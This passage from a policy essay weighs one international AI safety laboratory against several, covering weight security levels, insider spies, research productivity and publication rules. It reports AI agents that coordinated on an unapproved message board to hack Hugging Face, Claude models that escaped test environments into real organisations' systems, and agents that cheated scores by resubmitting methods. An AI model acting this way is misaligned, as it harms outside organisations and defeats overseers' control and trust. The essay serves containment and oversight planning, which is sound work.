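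A model can also be split, at least in storage. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights of an international project's models and giving a part to each of nine founding members, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds agreed. In the simplest version, any six parts would be enough. If each member independently had a 5% chance per year of having its part stolen, the chance of thieves getting at least six parts in one year would be about 1 in 900,000. If each part instead had a 5% chance per year of being destroyed, the chance of losing four or more parts, and therefore the model, would be about 0.06%.

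Storing the weights in encrypted pieces is an excellent way to protect a model that nobody is using. But researchers would have to reassemble the weights to run or retrain the model, which a working laboratory would do nearly every day. Four governments could also sabotage an experiment without breaking in, by refusing to decrypt the model.

Some sabotage would do harm without shutting the laboratory down. An attacker might alter a monitoring tool so that it missed one kind of hidden flaw, and every country that adopted the tool would then miss it too. A team at a second site that rebuilt the tool from the written method would have a fair chance of noticing the alteration. A copy of the laboratory's files would not give the same protection, because it could contain the altered tool.

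A single laboratory could keep a dormant backup of its files in another country, which would help it recover from ordinary destruction. But any backup that included model weights would be another target for thieves. Splitting the backup into encrypted parts would largely avoid this problem but make restarting slower. That seems a good compromise if an interruption of a few months is tolerable. Such an interruption would be much less tolerable if a state had attacked the laboratory to blind the other parties just as it began a covert programme.

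### What it takes to keep out a leading state

The 2% figure assumes that someone knows how to protect a site from the best-equipped attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out what this would require, drawing on interviews with about thirty experts. It lists 38 ways of stealing a model's weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the site can probably stop | Independent layers of security |
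|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Four |
| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and expected some of the necessary measures to take perhaps five years. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories had only just finished SL2 or were reaching SL3. Companies don't publish enough for outsiders to check this.

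Planning for better security has advanced since then. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of a standard that AI companies could meet by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people who spend years on it, have a budget of up to $1 billion and know techniques years ahead of anything public. An international laboratory holding dangerous models would have to expect attacks on this scale.

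Under the proposed design, the whole research network would have no connection to outside networks. Inside it, the weights would sit in a more isolated area called a weight enclave, where only tested and digitally signed software could run. Two authorised people would have to be present in any area that held protected material. Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. This works because the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. At 100 kilobits a second, for example, a thief would need about five years to send out 2 terabytes.

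Each enclave would have to stand in a single facility, although the wider network could join several. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, and any transfer above the data limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Several laboratories could meet the standard, but each one that held weights would need its own enclave, guards and security-cleared staff. This favours a single site or a very small number, as does RAND's advice to keep weights in few places and let few people use them. However, RAND was advising individual companies and did not compare one international laboratory with several.

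By August 2026, a facility at this level looked feasible for some purposes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that governments can already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models, though with fixed software and limited connections and physical access. Such a facility might suit some dangerous-capability tests, but much less so misalignment research, because those researchers keep changing how they train a model. Thiergart and colleagues would allow training in an enclave but prohibit interactive coding there, so a researcher who wanted to change one line of a training program would have to wait for someone to test and sign it.

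Methods are much harder to protect than weights, because someone can give away know-how, such as a more efficient way of training a model, in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to this know-how. At the highest level, the measures include housing staff on site, limiting their travel, and dividing them into sealed compartments, with nobody ever working in more than one. A single laboratory could probably impose these rules more consistently than five could. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the rules would be hard to apply to AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from several areas.

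None of this protects the laboratory well from its host. RAND lists a military takeover among the ways to steal weights, and notes that protection is much harder in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding member a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The switch could stop a host from running seized models on the project's chips, but the host could still move any weights it had copied to chips elsewhere. Bengio's argument against a single point of failure applies here, but a network would limit what a host could seize only if it divided its material among its sites.

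### What Fuchs and Khan show about insiders

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project in support of MAGIC's security plan, saying it stayed secret until 1946. The American government announced the project in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union already knew the project's purpose by then, although most of the project's workers had not been aware of it before the announcement.

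Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who had fled the Nazis and become a British subject. He went to the United States with the British scientific mission in 1943, and from 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Fuchs did not confess until 1950.

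Los Alamos was about as close to MAGIC's design as any real laboratory has been. It was remote and guarded, and censors read the mail. But the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs had permission to be there, and the director, Robert Oppenheimer, encouraged scientists from different groups to discuss their work because it helped them solve problems. American officials had relied largely on Britain's assurance that Fuchs was trustworthy. An international laboratory would face the same difficulty with every member state, since it would have no intelligence service of its own to check what governments told it about their scientists.

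The Fuchs case is weaker evidence against multinational staff than it first appears, because Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, independently gave the Soviet Union information about the same bomb that Fuchs did. The case also does not show that several sites would have been safer. Before Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, he worked in New York on a method of enriching uranium, and he passed on secrets from there as well.

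Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about uranium centrifuges from a multinational project spread over several sites. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up Urenco to enrich uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. In 1972 Khan joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent some time at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 knowing the designs and the companies that supplied the parts, and used this knowledge in the country's nuclear weapons programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

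Khan's case shows how cooperation can give someone an innocent reason to see a secret document. The German and Dutch partners had to understand each other's designs, so somebody had to translate them. A single laboratory with one working language would need fewer such exchanges. It would still need contractors, as would a purely national project. Khan was not a citizen of any Urenco country, so his case is weak evidence about whether member states would plant spies.

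AI companies have a similar problem with contractors. Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a chain of security breaches at other companies. This was much the same route as Khan's, although using a model is less serious than holding its weights. Pakistan needed years to build and run centrifuges from the stolen designs, but a state with enough chips could run stolen weights almost at once.

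The states most capable of an SL5 attack on a multinational laboratory probably include the United States and China, whose membership would matter most to the agreement. The laboratory would therefore have to defend itself against states that nominated its staff. When applying the two-person rule, it could pair people from rival countries, so that each had a reason to report the other. This is one of the few security advantages of multinational staff, though it would work better against copying files than against remembering ideas and passing them on.

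The number of people with access may matter more than the number of sites. Suppose each person has an independent 0.1% chance a year of passing on a serious secret. With 30 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 3%, with 300 it is about 26%, and with 3,000 it is about 95%. Five sites with 30 people each would have a 14% chance, so they would be safer from insiders than one site with 300. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to use the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Such a limit would be very hard to keep at a single laboratory that took in visiting scientists from forty countries.

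### The testing accidents of 2026

In July 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' computer systems without help from a foreign spy or disloyal employee.

AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The attack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the investigation that about 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to be in a separate test environment. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account of the same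 report by the company noze, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and got into the real systems of three organisations. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were affected.

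That is about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a laboratory carrying out 10,000 similar runs a year would have roughly a 35% chance of at least one escape a year. This estimate is rough because the six runs came from three incidents and so were not independent. A laboratory for exempt research might also have more escapes, since it would deliberately remove safeguards.

These incidents are good evidence that dangerous tests need purpose-built containment. Both companies employ skilled security staff, and both relied on test environments that turned out to have a route to the internet. A laboratory with no physical connection to outside networks, as in the SL5 draft, would remove that route. Most cyberattack tests could still run on a mock network inside the laboratory, though it may be less realistic than the internet.

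The incidents are much weaker evidence for having only one such laboratory. Three well-built sites that each did a third of the tests would have about the same total chance of an escape as one well-built site that did them all. A single site would be safer only if governments could not afford to contain several properly, or if it led researchers to run fewer tests. A remote location would not help much by itself. Distance protects people from a reactor accident, but a model with a network connection can do as much harm from an island as from a city.

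A single site would also concentrate the danger. Its most deceptive models and those best at cyberattacks would share a building, a maintenance team and perhaps some software, so one flaw in containment could release several of them together. In the Hugging Face incident, agents in nominally separate environments still found a way to cooperate, so this risk is not just theoretical. Separate, unconnected sites would limit the worst case. A single laboratory could get some of the same protection from separate buildings with separate networks, but its managers would face constant pressure to connect them for convenience.

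I think the case for purpose-built containment is much stronger than the worry about concentrating the danger in one place, because the incidents happened where containment was lacking, and a well-sealed laboratory might never release anything. But this supports a high standard of containment at every site and does not settle how many sites there should be. A single laboratory also would not prevent accidents like these if companies could still test their own models before release, so the agreement would need to apply the same containment rules to those tests, wherever they took place.

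### What evidence would settle it

Red teams, groups hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses, could give better estimates than the made-up 5% and 2%. Governments could fix a total security budget and ask designers to plan both one laboratory and three laboratories within it. Red teams would then attack working mock-ups of both plans, using dummy weights and insiders who had agreed to help. If splitting the budget made each site only slightly easier to rob, the case for a network would improve, but each of the three sites would still need to have about a third of the single site's risk for the network to be as safe.

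The same teams could measure how many weaknesses the sites share by trying each successful attack at the other sites. If most attacks worked everywhere, a network would offer little protection against a saboteur unless the sites used different suppliers and software. Records of past thefts are a poor substitute for these trials because, according to RAND's experts, the public never learns of most advanced state operations. A site with no known thefts may have had some that nobody detected.

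To test recovery from sabotage, governments could shut down a working laboratory without warning and time how long a backup took to resume its experiments. If the backup resumed them within a few weeks, there would be much less reason to keep a second laboratory permanently active, but if it took a year, there would be a strong case for at least two.

Containment would take longer to prove. A new laboratory would need about 70,000 runs without an escape to show, with 95% confidence, that its escape rate was lower than the one in Anthropic's review, and about 700,000 to show that it was ten times lower. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that reviewers catch every escape. The laboratory should therefore start with weaker models and have outsiders plant fake escapes in its records to measure how many its reviewers miss.

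## What one laboratory would do to safety research and access to its results

Even a laboratory completely secure against theft would be a bad idea if its research were slow or its findings never reached the people who run AI models. Confining exempt research to one place affects both, because it determines who can work on a problem and with what equipment, and it gives the laboratory's managers control over what everyone else learns.

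### Gains and losses from working in one place

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes how one laboratory would likely help safety research. Companies tend to spend too little on this research because it is a public good. A large international project could provide far more computing power and engineering help than a university can, attract people who would not otherwise work on safety, and share results quickly between teams. Teams would also duplicate less work.

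The main loss from using a single laboratory would be variety. Even Hausenloy and colleagues, who propose the laboratory, concede that a variety of approaches would probably speed up safety research. They would limit the loss by leaving some fundamental work, such as interpretability and mathematical proofs of a system's limits, to researchers outside MAGIC. They also suggest letting scientists work remotely, but this is hard to reconcile with their plan to disconnect sensitive systems from outside networks.

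Variety in research approaches matters because most ideas fail. If each of five approaches had an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, a field that tried all five would have a 41% chance of success. A field that put all its effort into one approach would have a much lower chance, unless the extra effort greatly improved that approach's odds. One laboratory could try all five, but a single director and approval committee might keep choosing the approaches they already understood.

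A single laboratory need not have long queues for reviewing proposals. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait for a review panel is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a review, where ρ is the share of time the panel is busy. If a review takes a week on average, the average wait is four weeks for a panel that is busy 80% of the time and nineteen weeks for one that is busy 95% of the time. Five laboratories with one panel each, all 80% busy, would each have the four-week wait. One laboratory with five panels and a shared queue could handle the same proposals with an average wait of about four days, because no panel would sit idle while proposals were waiting. Long queues would therefore arise mainly if governments paid for too few reviewers, or if every proposal also needed a signature from the same few officials.

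### Evidence from large and small teams

The best-known evidence that small groups do a different kind of science comes from Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which Nature published in 2019. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. For each one they calculated a disruption index:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

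F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A paper scores close to 1 if later researchers cite it and stop citing the work it drew on, and close to −1 if they nearly always cite it together with that work.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), a preprint of the study, reports that disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one member to fifty. A solo author was as likely as a five-person team to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. About a third of the effect arose because different kinds of people chose different kinds of work. The rest remained when Wu and colleagues compared each scientist's work on teams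 of different sizes.

Later researchers have disputed this result, mainly because large teams cite more references. For example, a paper with F = 30, B = 10 and R = 60 scores 0.2. If it had twenty more references, ten of the thirty papers that cited it but none of its original references might also cite one of the additions, and another hundred papers might cite only the additions. F and B would then both be 20, R would be 160, and the score would fall to zero, although the paper's ideas had not changed.

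Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, controlled for such changes and found a very weak effect in the opposite direction. Going from 2 authors to 25 raised the score by 0.09 standard deviations. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen's group had counted only five years of citations, and that work by small teams often takes a decade or more to attract attention. When they used windows of ten years or longer and controlled for the number of references, they found that smaller teams did score higher.

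In an October 2026 preprint, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size for every citation window they tried, from two years to thirty, so longer windows do not restore the small-team advantage under this method. They also built a version of the index that compares a paper with one reference at a time, and it identified prize-winning work better than the standard index did. The preprint is new, and they acknowledge that deleting references changes more than the length of the list. But they show the flaw in the index directly, and the small-team advantage now looks too uncertain to support a decision about a treaty.

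Even if the original finding about team size were well established, it would apply poorly to a single AI laboratory. Computing and engineering were among the few consistent exceptions, perhaps because researchers in those fields publish mostly at conferences, which the database of papers left out. More importantly, the finding concerns the size of teams, not the number of laboratories, and one laboratory could house forty teams of five.

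James Evans drew more relevant advice from the study. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, he recommends funding many small, largely disconnected efforts, and says funders should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank". A single laboratory could fund small teams but would struggle to keep them disconnected, since they would share a director, a canteen and a review committee. Wu's group also found that small teams with grants from leading government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, and suggested that cautious reviewers might be the reason. That finding depends on the same disputed index, but if it is right, exempt research could have the same problem, because a committee would have to approve all of it.

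### What ITER's delays suggest

ITER, the fusion experiment in France, is an example of an international laboratory that ran late. Under its 2016 schedule, the machine would have produced its first plasma in 2025 and started experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a future power station, in 2035. A new schedule moved the start of research to 2034 and the deuterium-tritium experiments to 2039 (ITER, 2024). The project dates back to 1985, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, puts the earliest operating target in the mid-2010s and the total delay at about 18 years.

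The nine-year gap between 2025 and 2034 overstates ITER's recent delay. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* explains that the first plasma in 2025 would have been a brief test at 100 kiloamperes, while research in 2034 would start with a more complete machine designed to run at 15 megaamperes. The date for deuterium-tritium operation is a fairer comparison. In 2016 it was 19 years away, in 2035, and it is now set for 2039, a delay of four years. Assembly has since gone better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main sections almost six months ahead of the new schedule.

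Little of what delayed ITER applies to building an AI laboratory. Cracks in the pipes that cool ITER's thermal shield caused part of the delay, and workers had to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe. Nobody had built such a machine before, and the partners supplied many of its parts themselves. An AI laboratory would buy the same chips as everyone else and could open with a few hundred of them.

The lesson from ITER that does apply is the risk of depending on one facility. Other fusion experiments continue when ITER is delayed, but if the only lawful laboratory for exempt research opened four years late, nobody could lawfully do that research in the meantime. A treaty could avoid this by letting existing laboratories continue under temporary licences until the new one had completed some agreed experiments.

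### Whether people or models are the scarce resource

A central laboratory is most attractive if good safety researchers are scarce and need to be brought together. Recent experiments with automated researchers suggest that, for some problems, a shortage of human researchers may no longer be the main constraint.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each problem, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and trying training methods, and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip.

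The agents tried to improve three to five tests for each problem. On each test, their score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. This mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so they couldn't succeed by improving results only on an easy test. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

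For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Chen's group compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems and had up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that for deception the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the human researchers 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

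The contest favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But thirty searches that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, which also suggests that expert guidance mattered little.

Experiments like these need very little computing power. Half an hour on one chip is about 10^18 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. Sixteen chips could train all 1,601 methods the agents proposed in about 50 hours. Under the draft, much of this work would stay lawful outside the laboratory, which would reduce the harm from concentrating the rest there.

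Access to the right models is harder to get. In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Nine agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers, for about $18,000. Two of the researchers had closed 23% in a week with existing methods. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

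Chen's group had more success with a company model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the improved model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best fix used only about 2,400 training examples. The team could run this experiment because Anthropic gave them an unreleased model, which an international laboratory could not simply download.

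*International Institutions for Advanced AI* raises a concern about drawing safety researchers away from companies. Researchers who work near the developers better understand how a model came to behave as it does, and a company that loses them may have nobody who can apply a fix. The paper suggests that the problem would shrink if safety work became a profession separate from development. Under a halt it would shrink further, because companies would have fewer new models to study, but they would still be running their old ones and need people who understood them.

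Automated research still needs people. Chen's group chose problems that existing tests can measure, which the paper's new title reflects better than the original, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Nobody has a good test for whether a future model's goals are safe. On questions like that, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. In Chen's study, monitors caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. For the hardest problems, people whose judgement others trust, and independent groups to check them, are probably still scarce.

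The same experiments offer some evidence on whether teams should work separately. In the study by Wen's group, agents that started in nine different directions progressed faster than agents left to choose for themselves, which soon converged on a few ideas. Chen's group gave five agents different starting ideas and saw no benefit. Stopping those agents from reading each other's results reduced the improvement from 23.3% to 17.1%, although the group ran each condition only once. On balance, these results favour having groups start from different ideas but share their results early. A single laboratory could organise this if its director wanted to, as could several laboratories if their security rules allowed it.

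### Why the laboratory would vet its findings

MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with member states, because a safety method can also make the largest models stronger. One example is a way to get the same performance from a smaller model. If such a method leaked, the harm might outweigh the benefit of the safety research.

Vetting makes sense for that kind of finding, but much safety work is different. Most of the agents' fixes in Chen's study trained a model on its own answers or on simple rules, and made it more honest without any sign of making it more capable. Attackers could misuse a few of the fixes in another way. One common technique trains a model to prefer the better answer in each of many pairs, so an attacker with the same pairs could swap the preferred answers and train a model to give worse ones. The added danger is modest, because attackers can already remove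 a model's safety training fairly easily.

Vetting would mostly harm people outside the laboratory. Suppose a company in a non-member state runs a medical assistant built on an openly released model. The laboratory discovers that a popular way of training such assistants teaches them to hide their mistakes, and it develops a fix of 2,000 training examples. While reviewers decide whether to release the fix, the company's assistant keeps hiding mistakes from doctors. The company may not know about the problem, and under a single-site rule it could not lawfully create a deceptive model to look for it.

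After finishing, the reviewers could send the company the examples, send only a warning, or offer to repair the model themselves. A warning would at least let the company withdraw the assistant. A repair would keep the examples secret, but the company would have to hand over its model, including anything in it that competitors might want, and trust the laboratory not to add anything harmful. A company whose government distrusted the laboratory's members would probably refuse the repair.

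*International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests a more open policy for its AI Safety Project. The project would publish findings that matter for safety. It would own other valuable inventions collectively, or license them cheaply to members, to give states a reason to join. This is a good rule when the two categories are separate, but it doesn't cover methods that make a model both safer and more capable, which are the reason for vetting.

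### How smallpox research worked under similar rules

Governments have already confined one kind of dangerous research to a few sites. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. The last person known to have died of it was Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham who worked above a smallpox laboratory and died in 1978. Most laboratories then destroyed their samples or gave them up. Since the mid-1980s, only two have had permission to keep the live virus, called variola. One belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. The other is Russian and has been at the Vector institute in Siberia since 1994.

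WHO had intended to end the research altogether. It planned for both laboratories to destroy their stocks in 1993, then in 1995, then in 1999. As the 1999 date approached, the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, agreed to keep the virus temporarily so that scientists could finish essential work. It set up an advisory committee to review every proposed experiment with live variola and report on the results each year. WHO teams also inspect both laboratories every two years.

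The committee supported work on variola's genes, diagnostic tests, antiviral drugs, infections in animals and safer vaccines. In 2004 it recommended allowing scientists to insert a marker gene into the virus to speed up drug screening. Critics objected that this was genetic engineering of one of the deadliest known viruses. The case is a fair example of how a committee that exists to approve research may gradually approve more of it.

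The programme produced useful results. Scientists sequenced dozens of strains, and tested drugs and the blood of vaccinated volunteers against the live virus. American regulators approved the antiviral drug tecovirimat in 2018, a safer vaccine in 2019 and a second drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. The vaccine proved valuable against mpox, a related disease that spread around the world in 2022, but trials found that tecovirimat did not heal mpox patients' sores any faster than a placebo.

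It is harder to say how much of this depended on the two authorised laboratories. Monkeys infected with variola did not develop an illness enough like human smallpox, so regulators approved tecovirimat largely on evidence from monkeypox in monkeys and rabbitpox in rabbits, which scientists can study in many other laboratories. Tests on live variola helped to confirm that the drug worked against that virus too. A similar division might suit AI, with researchers doing most of their work on weaker models and using the exclusive laboratory for a final check.

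Scientists published the results in ordinary journals and put the genetic sequences in public databases, and WHO released the committee's reports. This openness created a risk that early researchers could hardly have estimated. In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered by post for about $100,000. WHO forbids other laboratories to hold more than a fifth of variola's genome, but nobody can withdraw the published sequence. Reviewers of AI research would face the same difficulty, because they would have to guess what people could do with a finding ten years later.

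Publication also did not ensure that everyone benefited. Private companies owned the drugs and the vaccine, and the American government bought much of the supply. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which has had mpox outbreaks for decades, received its first large delivery of the vaccine only in September 2024, although doctors there had been free to read the research for years. A treaty would therefore need to specify who supplies the repaired model, the computing power and the engineers, as well as who may read the paper.

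The smallpox virus stocks still exist, although every deadline for destroying them has passed. In 2002 the World Health Assembly allowed the research to continue without a fixed end date, and debates in 2011, 2014 and 2019 produced no new date. The American and Russian governments argued that they still needed the virus to develop drugs and vaccines, especially as a terrorist or another state might have a hidden supply. Opponents replied that scientists had finished the essential work and that every year of storage risked an escape. In 2013 most members of the advisory committee thought that live variola was still needed for drug research, but no longer for diagnostic tests or vaccines. Cheap DNA synthesis then gave each side a new argument. Supporters of keeping the stocks could say that defences had to be ready because someone might recreate the virus in a laboratory, while opponents could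 say that scientists could recreate it themselves if they ever needed it.

Smallpox is good evidence that states can confine research to a few places for decades and still get results from it. It is weaker evidence for a single multinational laboratory, because each smallpox site belongs to its own government, and WHO could not have seized the virus if either had refused to cooperate. It is also little evidence that confined research would be fast enough for AI. Nineteen years passed between the committee's creation and the first approved drug, but nobody was catching smallpox in the meantime. Millions of people already use AI models, so a similar delay in fixing one could do far more harm.

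### Rules for publishing and repeating the work

The laboratory's founders would have to choose a publication rule before it had any findings whose release people could dispute. The four options below are inferences from existing practice and the proposals.

| Rule | What an outside company receives | Who can check the finding | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish after 90 days unless reviewers object | The method, code and data | Anyone who may lawfully do the experiment | A method that also strengthens models gets out |
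| Publish the result but withhold the method | A warning and some measurements | Visiting scientists at the laboratory | Companies ignore the warning or can't act on it |
| Share with member states only | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | Experts from member states | Models elsewhere stay faulty |
| Repair models on request | A repaired model | The company, by testing it before and after | Companies refuse to hand over their models |

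Publishing results after 90 days seems the best default. Security researchers already do something similar when they give a software company a set period to repair a flaw before describing it publicly. Under a deadline, reviewers must give reasons for secrecy, whereas they could delay indefinitely if publication required their approval. For the minority of findings that would strengthen other models, the laboratory could publish a warning and repair models on request. Sharing results only with members is the worst choice for safety, because a dangerous model can harm people outside its owner's country.

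Reviewers would also need a way to tell which findings to withhold. They could give each new method to a separate team inside the laboratory, with a month to make a standard model as capable as possible, and compare the result with that of a team without the method. If the two models were about equally capable, the laboratory should publish the method. This test would miss uses that took longer than a month to discover, but would be better than relying on the reviewers' impressions.

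A second team in the same building may not be enough to check the laboratory's claims. If a fifth of the laboratory's initial findings are wrong, a second team that designs its own tests and catches 70% of the errors would leave about 7% of the surviving findings wrong. A team that borrows the first team's tests and catches only 20% of the errors would leave about 17% wrong. The founders could require the second team to write its tests before seeing the first team's, and could invite scientists from companies and non-member states to watch. A second site under different management would probably be more independent.

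### Trials that governments could run first

Automated researchers make part of this question cheap to investigate. At the prices Chen's group reports, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 to run, so a hundred searches would cost about $96,000 plus the cost of the chips. Researchers could let the agents share everything in half of the searches and keep them apart in the other half until they had final results. If the separate agents found methods that did better on unseen tests, concentration would appear to hurt research. If the sharing agents did clearly better, the concession by Hausenloy and colleagues would matter less, at least for problems that tests can measure.

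For harder problems, governments would need human teams and a way to count undetected mistakes. They could plant subtle errors in a set of safety findings, then give half of the findings to a second team inside a large laboratory and half to an outside group with the same time and computing power. If the outside group caught many more errors, outside replication would be worth the expense. If both groups caught about the same number, a single laboratory with good internal rules would be nearly as reliable as one whose findings were replicated outside.

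Researchers could test vetting on past work. A panel unfamiliar with later developments could read safety papers from several years ago and predict which methods others later used to build stronger models. Alternatively, the test could use unpublished methods whose effects a company had measured privately. If the panel did little better than chance, vetting would delay repairs without preventing much harm.

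The laboratory could hold a drill before it opened. It would invent a fault in a widely used model, send the repair through its full approval process, and time how long a small company in a non-member state took to receive and install it. Secrecy might be tolerable for many findings if that took two weeks, but if it took a year, the founders would need to change the rules before a real fault appeared.

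## Which states would consent

Good publication rules would achieve little if governments refused to join. A government that joined would have to close its own exempt research, probably including some work by its intelligence agencies, and rely on a laboratory it only partly controlled. Governments have tried to negotiate a similar arrangement once before, for the atomic bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

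On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His country was the only one with atomic bombs, and he offered to give them up. An international authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, as Barnard and colleagues had recommended, and would inspect whatever it left in national hands. Baruch added punishments for states that broke the rules, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them.

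The order of the steps favoured the United States. Other countries would first open their mines and plants to the authority. The Americans would wait until the whole system of control was working before they stopped making bombs, disposed of the ones they had and handed over the rest of what they knew.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed that order in his reply five days later. He proposed a convention that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy their stocks within three months after it took effect, and he left most of the details of control for later. He also refused to give up the veto. Countries friendly to the United States held most of the seats on the Security Council, so without the veto a majority could have approved action against the Soviet Union whenever the Americans wanted. The Soviet government objected to foreign inspectors and foreign ownership of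 its mines as violations of its sovereignty. By 1947 it was willing to accept periodic inspection of atomic plants, but it never accepted international ownership.

On 30 December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which in June 1948 vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports.

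Different terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin already had a bomb programme, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. But the quarrel over the order of steps would probably arise in any similar negotiation. The leading state has to give up an advantage now in return for assurances it can check only later, while the second state fears the agreement will keep it second. Even if the United States had destroyed every bomb, its scientists would still have known how to build one, and Soviet scientists would have needed permission to learn.

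An agreement that stopped frontier AI training would freeze national positions in much the same way. An exclusive laboratory would require more from both sides. The leader would have to lend its best models to an institution with staff from its main rival. The follower would have to stop its own dangerous-capability research, while the leader kept all its earlier test results.

### The United States

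The United States has the biggest lead to protect. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that, as of March 2025, it had about 75% of the computing performance in their data on AI supercomputers, compared with about 15% for China. These shares are rough because the data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, but the gap is wide enough that the order is probably right.

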